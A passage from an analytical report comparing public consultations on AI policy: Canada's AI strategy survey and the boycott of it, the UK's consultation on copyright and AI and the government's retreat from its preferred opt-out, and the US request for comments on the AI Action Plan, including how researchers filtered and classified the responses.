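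ISED asked, "What sector does your organization fall under?", and the number who replied, 1,860, is close to the number who were answering for an organisation. The 645 technology respondents make up less than 6% of all participants. The true share of technology workers is probably higher, since some people who answered as individuals must work in the industry, but ISED has no figure for them. Respondents could name several sectors, and the 1,860 gave 2,773 answers, so the percentages in ISED's table add up to about 149%, although the bottom line reads 100%.

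ISED's figures on location may show a larger imbalance. Among the 3,132 participants who gave one, 39% were in Ontario, 20.6% in British Columbia and 7.6% in Quebec. About 22% of Canadians live in Quebec, and Montreal has one of the country's three national AI institutes. Only two respondents said they were in the Northwest Territories, and Nunavut, where most people are Inuit, is not listed. Of those who gave their age, only 4% were under 25 and 5% were 65 or older. Nearly three quarters of participants gave no location or age, so the full sample may look different. Still, Quebec's share of participants is so far below its share of the population that ISED should have commented on it, but it did not.

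The 11,300 participants gave 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each out of a possible 26. Some skipped the themes that didn't interest them. Others may have found the questions too specialised, as the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost argued many of them were. ISED doesn't report how many people answered each question, so "respondents" could mean several thousand people under one theme and several hundred under another.

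Scassa thought the short timeline had favoured some groups over others, and the turnout cannot settle whether it did. The record number of responses shows that many people could meet the thirty-day deadline, but the people who could not are missing from the data.

### The groups that refused

The signatories of the open letter included Amnesty International's Canadian section, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association and YWCA Canada, and most of the individuals were academics. They made three demands of the government:

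1. extend the deadline to 2 February 2026;
2. reconstitute the task force so that it represented people more equitably and could address the harms of AI;
3. rewrite the survey as an unbiased instrument.

They also refused to take part because they believed the government wanted public legitimacy for a decision it had already made, and they said they would run their own People's Consultation on AI.

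The letter is dated 6 November, six days after the survey closed, so it came too late to persuade anyone else to stay away. ISED did not reopen the survey. The government published its summary on 2 February 2026, the date the signatories had proposed for the deadline, and the strategy appeared on 4 June. If ISED had closed the survey in February and taken the same three months to analyse the answers, it could have published the results in early May, a month before the strategy. The short deadline did not produce a fast strategy, though Solomon could not have known this in October, when he was aiming to release it by the end of the year.

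The people who boycotted the consultation were those most critical of its premises, so the remaining respondents probably accepted those premises more readily than Canadians interested in AI policy as a whole. If all 164 signatories had responded, they would have made up only 1.4% of participants. But the average participant answered few of the 26 questions, so if each signatory had answered all of them, they would have written about 6% of the answers. The loss in expertise may have been greater still, because the signatories included many of the country's specialists in privacy and technology law.

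The 3,020 people who answered OpenMedia's survey could have had more influence if they had filled in the government's form. They would have made up 21% of the enlarged sample, and officials would have had to decide how to count a comment campaign, as the European Commission did with its consultation on agriculture.

OpenMedia joined the boycott but did not stay silent. On 5 November it sent the minister the results of its own survey with a set of recommendations, explaining that it and its partners would not answer "biased questions". In this submission, 

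## The United Kingdom's consultation on copyright and AI, 2024 to 2026

The UK government consulted on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It set out four options, said which one it preferred and asked people to choose, whereas Canadian officials never asked respondents what they thought of the minister's priorities. Of the 10,112 online respondents, 3% chose the government's preferred option. Ministers dropped that option in March 2026, partly because of this result.

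### The dispute

Companies train generative AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many gathered from the web. Training involves copying, and under UK law copyright owners decide who may copy their work unless an exception applies. One exception permits data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) for non-commercial research. Another permits temporary copies that a technical process needs. Some developers say these exceptions cover their training. Copyright owners (rightsholders), from novelists to record companies, say the developers are infringing.

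Copyright law applies where the copying takes place. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, where they rely on a defence called fair use. A developer that copies a British novel in California is subject to American law for the copying, even if it sells the resulting model in London.

An earlier government consulted on the matter in 2021 and then decided to let companies mine copyright works for any commercial purpose, with no way for owners to refuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). That plan never became law.

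### Four options, one of them preferred

The Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), the consultation paper, offered these choices:

- do nothing, so that copyright law stays as it is;
- strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases and cannot avoid this by training abroad;
- create a broad exception, so that anyone may mine copyright works for any purpose without permission;
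- create an exception with an opt-out, so that developers may train on any work they can lawfully access unless its owner has reserved the rights.

The government preferred the opt-out, which resembles an existing EU rule. Copyright owners would reserve their rights in a form that software can read, and developers would have to be more open about what they trained on.

Officials openly preferred the opt-out. They wrote two paragraphs on doing nothing, four on licensing, four on the broad exception and eight on the opt-out, which they called "the primary object of this consultation". They warned that a licensing rule could badly damage the UK's AI sector. Ministers wrote in the foreword, "This status quo cannot continue." In the summary, they promised to use responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", which suggests they had already chosen, though elsewhere in the paper they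 wrote that they had not settled on the precise form of any new law.

The consultation was reasonably fair by the standard of the *Moseley* case. Officials listed the alternatives and explained why they disliked each one, so respondents could challenge those reasons.

The consultation form had 47 questions (Wilkins, 2025, *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence*). The first was whether respondents agreed that the opt-out was "most likely to meet the objectives set out above". One of those objectives was that developers should be able to use large volumes of online content easily. A songwriter who opposed that objective could truthfully answer yes and still oppose the policy. Respondents don't seem to have read the question so literally. BECS (2025), which collects payments for performers, began its answer with "No, it would be extremely damaging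 for the creative industries", which is about the policy's merits rather than its fit with the objectives.

The second question was which option respondents preferred, and why. Opponents could therefore reject the government's choice and explain why in the same place, which the Digital Fairness Act form did not allow.

### How the 88% came about

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the results in December 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It counted only the answers submitted through the online form. About 1,400 more people and organisations replied by email, which had no boxes to tick, so someone would have to read each email and judge which option, if any, the writer preferred. DSIT said that the emails generally reflected the same sentiments as the online responses.

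In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, officials added the preferences they could find in the emails. By then they counted 11,520 responses, including 1,410 emails.

| Option | Online form only (December 2025) | Online form and emails (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (preferred) | 3% | 3% |
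| Broad exception | 0.5% | "very low" |

Emails made up only 12% of all responses, so they must have differed considerably from the online answers to move the totals this far. If officials left the online count unchanged, roughly 430 emails favoured licensing and 440 favoured no change, though rounding could shift either number by about a hundred. Respondents using the online form chose licensing over no change by more than twelve to one, while people who wrote their own emails split about evenly.

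The likeliest explanation is that the two options were closer than their labels suggested. Many supporters of licensing told the government that they were content with copyright law as it stood, but wanted developers to disclose their training data so that owners could enforce their existing rights. None of the four options was worded as keeping the law and enforcing it. A worried illustrator had to choose between "Strengthen copyright" and "Do nothing", and few worried people would choose the second. Different labels might have moved many answers between those two options, which a split-ballot test could have shown.

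It would hardly have changed answers to the other two. Adding the top rows together gives a more reliable finding, that 95% of online respondents, or 91% when emailed responses are included, wanted no new exception for commercial AI training. The 88% figure alone overstates the demand for stricter copyright law.

The closed question also produced no percentages for ideas that fell between its options, because respondents could not select them. The alternative they suggested most often was a narrower exception, such as one for research or for tools that analyse material without generating anything that competes with it. *Copyright and AI* (Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues, 2025), the response of a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed leaving research and development free and requiring licences once a product reaches the market.

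The 88% has nevertheless become the standard figure. Prolific North's *Culture secretary Nandy* and the trade magazine Broadcast, covering a 2026 talk by the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, both reported that 88% of 11,500 respondents wanted licences in all cases, but the correct figure for that total is 81%.

### Who answered, and who helped them

Most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, many of them from individual artists, writers and performers. A smaller number came from technology companies. DSIT rightly cautioned that its percentages partly reflected the large response from creators. Opinion closely followed interest, with most creative respondents strongly opposing the opt-out and most technology respondents favouring either the opt-out or the broad exception. The overall percentages therefore mainly measure how many respondents came from each sector. If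 officials had given the two sectors equal weight, the result on whether to have an exception at all would have been much closer to even.

Companies and public bodies that use AI rather than build it had little representation on either side. The UK government acknowledged that the researchers and cultural heritage organisations that replied might not represent the full range of sectors using AI. If the consultation is judged by how well it represented everyone the policy affects, this gap may be more serious than the shortage of AI developers, because developers had the resources to reply and the largest ones did.

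Interested organisations helped mobilise creators to respond. Over 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers that these organisations had written and circulated. DSIT described this as just under a third of responses, but 3,000 is 26% of all responses, so DSIT's description fits the online total better.

Campaigners urged artists and writers to respond and offered help with their answers. The Mollusc Dimension's web page for artists and writers, *Respond to the Government Consultation on AI*, linked to draft answers and to tips for finishing the form "in no time at all". In *A call to AI action*, a contributor to the publishing trade magazine The Bookseller argued against the opt-out and urged colleagues to respond. Ciraolo (2025), in *Open letter*, called the consultation illustrators' "last chance" to object, and the heads of the Association of Illustrators and the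 Society of Authors signed. On a writers' forum, in the thread *UK Govt consultation on AI and Copyright*, a member with strong opinions on both subjects apologised for posting just before the deadline, having only just heard of the consultation. The thread also includes a template and guidance from the society that collects royalties for authors.

These templates let thousands of individuals answer a form that asked, among other things, about the legal effects of machine-readable rights reservations. Røed and Hansen found that prominence stops reducing bias in Commission consultations when the subject is complex, which would suggest a much lower turnout. In this case, the people who wrote the templates had already worked through the difficult material for respondents. Not all guidance did this. London Freelance's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of notes for freelance journalists,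 included an apology for not having had time to translate them from "consultationese".

The campaign's template responses don't account for the strong support for licensing. Even if all 3,000 came through the online form and chose licensing, removing them would leave about 5,900 of 7,100 responses, or 83%, in favour of licensing, and would raise support for the government's preferred option only from 3% to about 4%. The campaign also prompted people to write their own answers. These can't be separated out, but there seems little reason for a government to discount them, since they came from people with an interest in the matter who had learned of the consultation through the campaign.

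The UK government counted each template submission as a separate response, whereas the European Commission had left a campaign out of its percentages on dark patterns. The UK government also promised that a person would read every response, and about eighty officials did so, reading some 144 each. Its report quotes the argument in one template that the opt-out "would disproportionately harm small creators".

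Canadian critics who thought their survey biased boycotted it. British creators who distrusted theirs filled it in by the thousand, and the government had to publish the result. (Copyright drew many responses to the United States' consultation of early 2025 as well.)

### The retreat

When the consultation closed, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, acknowledged the opposition but still seemed intent on changing the law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK tech secretary suggests compromise on AI copyright proposal*.

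Meanwhile, Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amending a data bill before Parliament to place copyright and transparency duties on AI companies. Ministers blocked her amendments. More than 400 artists and music industry figures, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter backing the transparency amendments, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UK government reverses course on stance to let AI companies train*. Under the compromise in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the government did not have to accept the amendments, but it had to publish a report and an economic assessment covering all four options by 18 March 2026, with a progress statement before that (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). The December percentages appeared in the progress statement.

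Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle by November 2025, when she spoke of "resetting the discussion" (Complete Music Update, *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI*, 2025). The government also moved from open to targeted consultation, holding three ministerial round tables and then four working groups on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creators. The groups had more than 50 members from both the creative and technology sectors. Nandy told a House of Lords hearing in January 2026 that they had allowed "a far richer conversation" than the one between two opposed camps.

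At that hearing, she also said that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model" (Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026, transcript). Kendall agreed that it was probably the wrong approach and added that the option had not been terribly popular.

On 18 March the government published its report and dropped the opt-out as its preferred option, without choosing another. "We have listened," Kendall wrote in the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). The government also set aside the broad exception.

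The government did not adopt the licensing option, which had the most support among respondents. It declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, the option's main legal change, and chose not to intervene in the licensing market. Most respondents also wanted disclosure of training data, and Nandy had told the Lords in January that the government was committed to legislating on it. In March, the government instead offered to work with industry on best practice, which would inform "any future potential legislation". It also left open a narrower exception for purposes such as science and research. Copyright law stayed as it was, although ministers had said the existing position could not continue.

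### Why ministers changed course

The UK government said it dropped the opt-out because of strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and fast-moving developments in AI and in other countries. Ministers often say they have listened, so the claim that the consultation influenced the decision needs checking against the order of events.

The number of responses alone does not seem to have decided the outcome, because Kyle did not retreat in the spring of 2025, when officials already had the responses but may not have finished analysing them. Before the government changed course, there was a fight in Parliament, a legal duty to assess all the options and a new minister. Parliament's part seems especially large, because the Act required the government to examine the alternatives it had dismissed before it could carry out its preference. The numbers also helped Parliament. The chair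 of the Lords committee opened her questioning of Kendall and Nandy by citing the overwhelming majority in the progress statement. Shortly before the March 2026 decision, the same committee warned against a sweeping exception, as City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* reported.

The effect of the press campaign is harder to isolate. Over a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album in protest, as Armstrong of City St George's, University of London, described when the consultation closed. A Financial Times editorial of 4 March 2025, quoted in London Freelance (2025), said the plan "tilts the playing field against content creators". But the same organisations ran much of the campaign on every front. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, for example, set up a service for emailing MPs while the consultation was open,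 and Oyama (2025), in *Pact Response to AI Opportunities Plan*, urged television and film producers to use it. The press campaign helped produce the large number of consultation responses and also drew on it, so nobody can say what either would have achieved alone.

The weak economic case had an influence regardless of whose figures were right. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents only an illustration of likely costs and benefits. The problem was the opt-out. If opting out were easy, most valuable works might be withdrawn and developers would gain little. If it were hard, small creators would fail to do it, and the policy would in effect become the broad exception. Officials could not predict which would happen, but either way the policy would miss one of the government's own objectives.

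Respondents had put both halves of this argument to the government. Creators' groups said opting out would be impractical, and several developers of large models said it would be so easy that the exception would have little effect. Nandy told the Lords that opt-outs had problems "that we had not anticipated or fully understood" before the consultation. So the responses probably mattered for their arguments as well as their numbers, and a few dozen careful submissions could have supplied those arguments.

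The opt-out also lacked strong supporters. Google wanted a modified version, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, preferred the broad exception. The trade body techUK said that some of its members regarded the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary". Ministers had picked a compromise that one side hated and much of the other side considered second best. I suspect they could have overridden the 88% opposition more easily if the big developers had backed the opt-out.

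The case suggests that framing has little influence on people who already have settled views. The government named its preferred option, gave it the most space, argued against the alternatives and made it the subject of the first question. Almost no respondents were persuaded, and the clear preference probably helped campaigners by giving them one simple thing to oppose. Citizens without settled views might have been easier to influence, but few of them responded.

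The consultation's framing affected what officials learned. Many of their questions concerned how an opt-out should work, and respondents who opposed it explained how it should work if it had to exist. Officials asked nothing specific about enforcing existing law against unlicensed data mining, although many respondents wanted to discuss that most. They also made no concrete proposal on models trained abroad. In March 2026 the government cited gaps in the evidence as a reason not to legislate. Better questions might have filled some of them, but most of the gaps it named were about economic effects, which respondents could not easily have measured.

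### Since March 2026

Kendall promised further work in four areas. The government would consult in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. A taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would produce an interim report in the autumn. Officials would review the tools creators have to control their work online, and a working group would look at licensing for independent creators. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that the government repeated these plans in May in its reply to the Lords committee.

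Progress has been slow. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures, and on 27 August the government responded by pointing to the review of creators' tools that it had announced in March. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask when the digital replicas consultation would begin, whether the labelling report would still appear in the autumn and when the review would be published. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), begins with the more basic question of which minister and department are now responsible for AI and copyright.

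The courts may act before the government legislates. In November 2025 the High Court largely rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright in the UK, finding no evidence that the model contained copies of Getty's pictures. Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. The government's 2024 paper had cited the slowness of such cases as a reason to legislate.

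## The United States request for comments on the AI Action Plan, 2025

On 6 February 2025, while the British copyright consultation was still open, the White House asked Americans what a national AI policy should include. The request contained no numbered questions or list of options. People could write up to 15 pages on any AI topic and send them by email or post until 15 March. Officials later published 10,068 responses, most of them from individuals worried about copyright. The plan, published in July, did not mention copyright.

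### What officials asked for

President Trump had set the direction before anyone commented. On 20 January he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and on 23 January he ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, then sought comments through the National Science Foundation and NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research.

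The National Science Foundation's formal notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), said the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation. It added that Biden's order had held companies back. Anyone who responded to ask for more regulation therefore knew that the government saw regulation as the problem.

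The list of suggested topics was broader than those purposes. Several of its twenty entries concerned safety: risks, regulation and governance, technical and safety standards, cybersecurity, data privacy and security, and the "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs" (whether people can understand a model's answers and rely on them). The list also included intellectual property. Canadian officials, by contrast, mentioned neither privacy nor copyright in the 26 questions they asked that autumn. The American list omitted civil rights and discrimination, but respondents could raise any relevant topic, so the request's slant came from its preamble.

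Some respondents framed their arguments to fit that preamble. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, argued that the desired outcomes could not be achieved unless AI systems were trustworthy, safe and fair (quoted in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study of the responses by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025).

The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) encouraged "the American people" to send in policy ideas. People had 37 days to respond. The White House later described a "seven-week span", which is roughly right only if counted from the president's order, two weeks before the notice appeared.

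### Who answered

NITRD removed duplicates and submissions it judged non-responsive before posting the remaining 10,068, but did not say how many it removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many submissions, if any, came from comment campaigns. British officials counted every copy of a template letter, so the American and British totals are not directly comparable.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy, used AI to sort the responses and extract their recommendations. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, or 93%. About 95% of those individuals, who account for nearly nine in ten of all responses, wrote about AI and copyright, many of them about the effect on artists.

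The format helps explain the turnout. British creators needed templates to get through their form, while an American illustrator could email two angry lines. Officials also seem to have been lenient. They required every respondent to give a name, but they still posted the many submissions that were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym, which IFP found made up around 40% of those from individuals.

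IFP then turned to 721 submissions from organisations, which it thought most likely to contain substantive ideas, and drew 4,784 recommendations from them, between six and seven each. It tagged each recommendation with one or more of twenty topics and described eight of them in detail:

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
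| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

Infrastructure mostly means power, data centres, chip factories and the permits to build them. Recommendations on evidence of risks included standard tests of AI models, outside auditors, incident reporting and a well-funded government team to examine models. Security includes protecting models from theft, and some organisations wanted the government to require security testing. One recommendation can carry both the risk and security tags, so between 721 and 1,326 recommendations dealt with at least one of them. The infrastructure figure falls within that range, so organisations may have cared about infrastructure and about security or risk to a similar degree.

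IFP chose the eight topics because they overlapped with its own interests. It did not describe "standards & regulation" or "data & IP" in the same detail, although both were among the three most popular topics. Counting recommendations also gives more weight to respondents who make many of them, so a company that files twenty small requests counts twenty times as much as a charity that makes one large demand.

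IFP reports that frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, focused on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Anthropic was a partial exception. Carvão and colleagues quote its view that the government should require developers to test their systems if evidence of critical national security risks emerged. Just Security, a website on national security law, compared the main submissions and noted that Anthropic also wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government, perhaps through a reworked version of the institute.

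### How a filter changes the public's weight

IFP judged that over 90% of the 9,313 individual submissions (about 8,400 or more) were extremely short, non-substantive and negative in tone. Carvão and colleagues, working on the same files, discarded 485.

Both teams used language models, so the gap comes from their different criteria. IFP wanted policy ideas that an official could act on. The Harvard team told its model to keep any comment with "a substantive opinion on AI policy" and to drop unserious, off-topic or vague ones. A one-line email telling the government to make AI companies pay artists meets the Harvard team's criteria but not IFP's.

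| Set of submissions | Total | From individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Published by officials | 10,068 | 9,313 (93%) |
| Harvard, after discards | 9,583 | at least 8,828 (92%) |
| IFP, source of the recommendations | 721 | none |

Neither the Harvard team nor IFP cleanly separated substantive responses from the rest. The Harvard team excluded "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" as offering nothing constructive, though it is a concrete request. It kept 463 other responses that, by its own account, contained no detailed policy recommendations but sent "a strong message", mostly that AI companies were stealing creative work. IFP's filter has a larger flaw, because it used the type of sender as a stand-in for quality and left out all individual submissions. If just over 90% of those were non-substantive, up to 930 were substantive, which may be more than all the organisational submissions IFP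 analysed.

IFP's approach is defensible for someone looking for proposals, and it saves a great deal of reading. It would be a bad way to find out what respondents cared about. Nearly nine in ten submissions are about copyright, but once individuals are left out, copyright falls under one of several popular headings.

### Harvard's "representative snapshot"

Carvão and colleagues sorted the 9,583 remaining comments into three groups. "Big Tech" included 16 companies, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but also Uber and Lockheed Martin. "Small Tech", with 249 comments, included all other technology companies and the venture capital firms that fund them. "Civil Society" included the other 9,318 comments.

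The study's Civil Society category, "everything else", includes private individuals, charities, universities, think tanks and governments, but also every trade association and any large company outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, therefore shares a category with the Leadership Conference, which readers will not expect from the label. When the model labelled a non-profit made up of technology companies as Big Tech, the team moved it to Civil Society by hand, although according to the study itself, industry associations "tend to reflect what established technology companies think".

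The mislabelling has a limited effect on the percentages because individuals make up most of the group. Organisations account for at most about 490 of its 9,318 submissions. Charts of civil society's views therefore mostly reflect the views of individuals worried about copyright, and show little about charities or trade associations.

The team also gave each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. Labels from two language models matched about 85% of the time, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. The model had to label comments that stressed American AI leadership in international competition as "National Security Hawk". Officials had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a respondent who merely echoed the question could get that label.

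The respondents chose themselves, as they did in the European clock-change consultation. Despite what Carvão and colleagues write, the volume of responses therefore does not offer "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". A random sample of Americans, asked an open question about AI, would not have focused 95% of its answers on copyright. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which respondents worried about jobs, human autonomy, democracy and human rights.

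Judged by how well they represent the people AI policy affects, the responses do better for creators, who responded in large numbers. Nobody has shown a comparable turnout by patients or by workers whom software screens out of jobs. The collection is strong on expertise, with detailed filings from the leading developers, universities, security specialists and hundreds of other organisations.

Carvão and colleagues' close reading of 45 submissions is the more useful part of their study. It showed, for instance, that Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards and documentation, while Meta and several venture capital firms pushed harder against regulation. But 34 of the 45 submissions came from companies, investors or business associations, and none came from a private individual, despite the study's title, *The People Have Spoken*.

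### The plan beside the comments

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It has 28 pages and no legal force, though the president signed three binding executive orders alongside it. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, compared it with 755 comments from organisations. (That is exactly the number left when IFP's 9,313 individuals come out of the total.)

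Organisations got much of what they wanted on infrastructure. Data centres and energy make up one of the plan's three pillars, and one of the executive orders speeds up federal permits for data centres. The IAPP thought the White House had gone further than commenters suggested, partly by cutting environmental rules to speed up permits. Other analyses suggest that some commenters did ask for such cuts. IFP found a cluster of requests to narrow the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of federal decisions, and Just Security reports that OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed partial exemptions from it.

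The White House plan told federal agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. The IAPP lists this among the new ideas that departed from the comments. Yet Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, had all asked the federal government to override state AI laws. The only new part may have been the use of funding to pursue that goal.

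The plan partly met requests on safety evaluation. It supports testing AI systems and researching how they work, with NIST, the federal standards agency, doing much of the work. This covers a good part of what organisations requested on evidence of risks. However, the plan does not require developers to test their systems, and it sets no guardrails for high-risk uses such as lending or hiring, although the IAPP lists such guardrails among the commenters' most common priorities. The administration also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

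The administration later abandoned its light-touch approach to testing. By June 2026 it was proposing a system for vetting AI models, and some in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The comments are unlikely to have caused this change, because the comment period had closed more than a year earlier.

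The plan does not address copyright. Creators and publishers had asked for licensing or stronger protection, while OpenAI and Google had asked the government to protect the fair use defence. Filtering of the comments does not explain the omission, because the IAPP found that copyright was among the organisations' most common concerns too. In his speech launching the plan, however, the president said that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

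American officials could avoid discussing copyright more easily than British ministers, because Parliament could quote the percentages from the UK consultation. The Americans asked no specific question about copyright, so they produced no such figures. IFP's 95% figure describes what people wrote about, but doesn't show how many supported each rule. When the White House announced the comments in April, it said they ranged from chip manufacturing to scientific research and didn't mention copyright. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

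### Whether the comments changed anything

No published study appears to have measured the comments' influence on the plan. Researchers can't compare a draft with the final version, as they do for US regulations, because the White House didn't publish a draft for comment. Respondents also had to include a statement letting the government reuse their text "without attribution", which makes borrowed ideas harder to trace.

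Aaronson and Moreno come closest, but they studied a different American request. In February 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are publicly available. It received 326, 74% of them from individuals. Aaronson and Moreno compared this with consultations in Australia and Colombia and concluded that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to the comments. They looked for evidence that governments had used the feedback, which is a reasonable test of openness but can miss influence that officials never acknowledged. They also fault all three governments because less than 1% of the population took part, a standard that the clock-change consultation also failed to meet.

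The IAPP's comparison can't settle the matter either, because where the plan matches the comments, officials may have taken up a suggestion or may have agreed with it all along. Prior agreement looks like the stronger explanation for most of the matches. Commenters called for AI education and job training, but the president had signed orders on both before the plan came out. He had also committed to removing burdens on AI companies before the request went out. And fighting "woke AI" is a priority in the plan, though only a few organisations had raised it.

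The comments could still have shaped the plan's details, such as which permits to speed up or what NIST should test. Someone could check by searching the published comments for specific proposals that appear in the plan but in no earlier government document. IFP's searchable database would make this fairly quick.

### Two requests with opposite aims

Other American requests for comment on AI roughly show the effect of a request's stated purpose. On 13 April 2023, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI developers to account. In its Federal Register notice (2023), it sought ways to show outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Its 34 questions covered matters such as audits, assessments and certification, and presupposed that some such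 checks were worthwhile. The officials did raise doubts, including the risk that a narrow audit gives false comfort, and they invited input on questions they had not asked.

On 26 September 2025, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, as the Action Plan had instructed. All six questions in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concerned barriers, and OSTP asked respondents to cite the federal code where applicable. OSTP acknowledged in the background section that AI's benefits could not come through complete deregulation, but it didn't ask which protections were missing.

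In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, the research and advocacy group EPIC rejected the premise that existing laws are a hindrance and called on OSTP to withdraw the request. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, accused the office of "advancing predetermined deregulatory conclusions". The complaint is fair, though a company opposed to audits could have said something similar about the 2023 questions. Opponents of deregulation could still use the consultation to ask for regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked for mandatory independent audits of high-risk AI, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). Axios considered the outcome predictable because the administration had favoured deregulation before it read any comments.

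| Request | Purpose | Days open | Responses | From individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability, 2023 | Find ways to show that AI is trustworthy | 60 | Over 1,440 | About 87% |
| AI Action Plan, early 2025 | Sustain dominance, avoid burdens | 37 | 10,068 | 93% |
| AI research plan, spring 2025 | Rewrite the federal research strategy | 30 | 333 | No figure |
| Regulatory reform, autumn 2025 | Find rules that hinder AI | 31 | "Hundreds" | No figure |

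The 2023 figures come from NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), and the research plan figures come from NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The accountability request and the Action Plan request had nearly opposite purposes, but individuals dominated the responses to both, and many people wrote about copyright each time. Creators seem to have used each request to tell the government about their own problem, whatever officials had asked.

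The purpose of the Action Plan request does not explain the number of responses either. Six weeks after it closed, the same office requested comments on the research plan, with the same talk of American dominance, and received about a thirtieth as many. The subject was much narrower, and officials had said they would consider the earlier comments again, so some people had no reason to write twice.

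Responding to the autumn request took more legal knowledge than most individuals have. *White House OSTP AI deregulation public comment period ends* (2025), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, counted only 243 comments shortly before the deadline and expressed hope that informative ones would now be less likely to be overlooked. Creators may also have given up after the July plan did not address their concerns. Any of these could account for the drop, and OSTP did not test which did.

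The breakdown of organisations by type can't be compared directly between 2023 and 2025 because the categories differ. In 2023, industry and its trade associations supplied about 48% of the roughly 175 institutional comments, non-profit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and research bodies 15%. For the Action Plan, Harvard's two technology groups total 265, about 35% of the organisations if all 265 were organisations. Adding trade associations and companies outside technology would raise that share, possibly above 48%, but Harvard includes them in civil society, so they can't be counted separately.

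The two administrations treated inconvenient comments differently. NTIA had an employee read every submission, and its *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reported where commenters agreed, including support from different constituencies for opening AI systems to more scrutiny. It too largely left out copyright, but it explained that the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already studying the subject, so an illustrator who had commented could at least learn which agencies were considering it.

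Organisations may also have changed what they emphasised. In 2023 leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. In autumn 2025 NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked the Trump administration to remove those commitments, arguing that their terms were vague and that existing law already covered the same issues. Both the questions and the president had changed by then, so the effect of the questions' wording can't be separated from the effect of the new administration.

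## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

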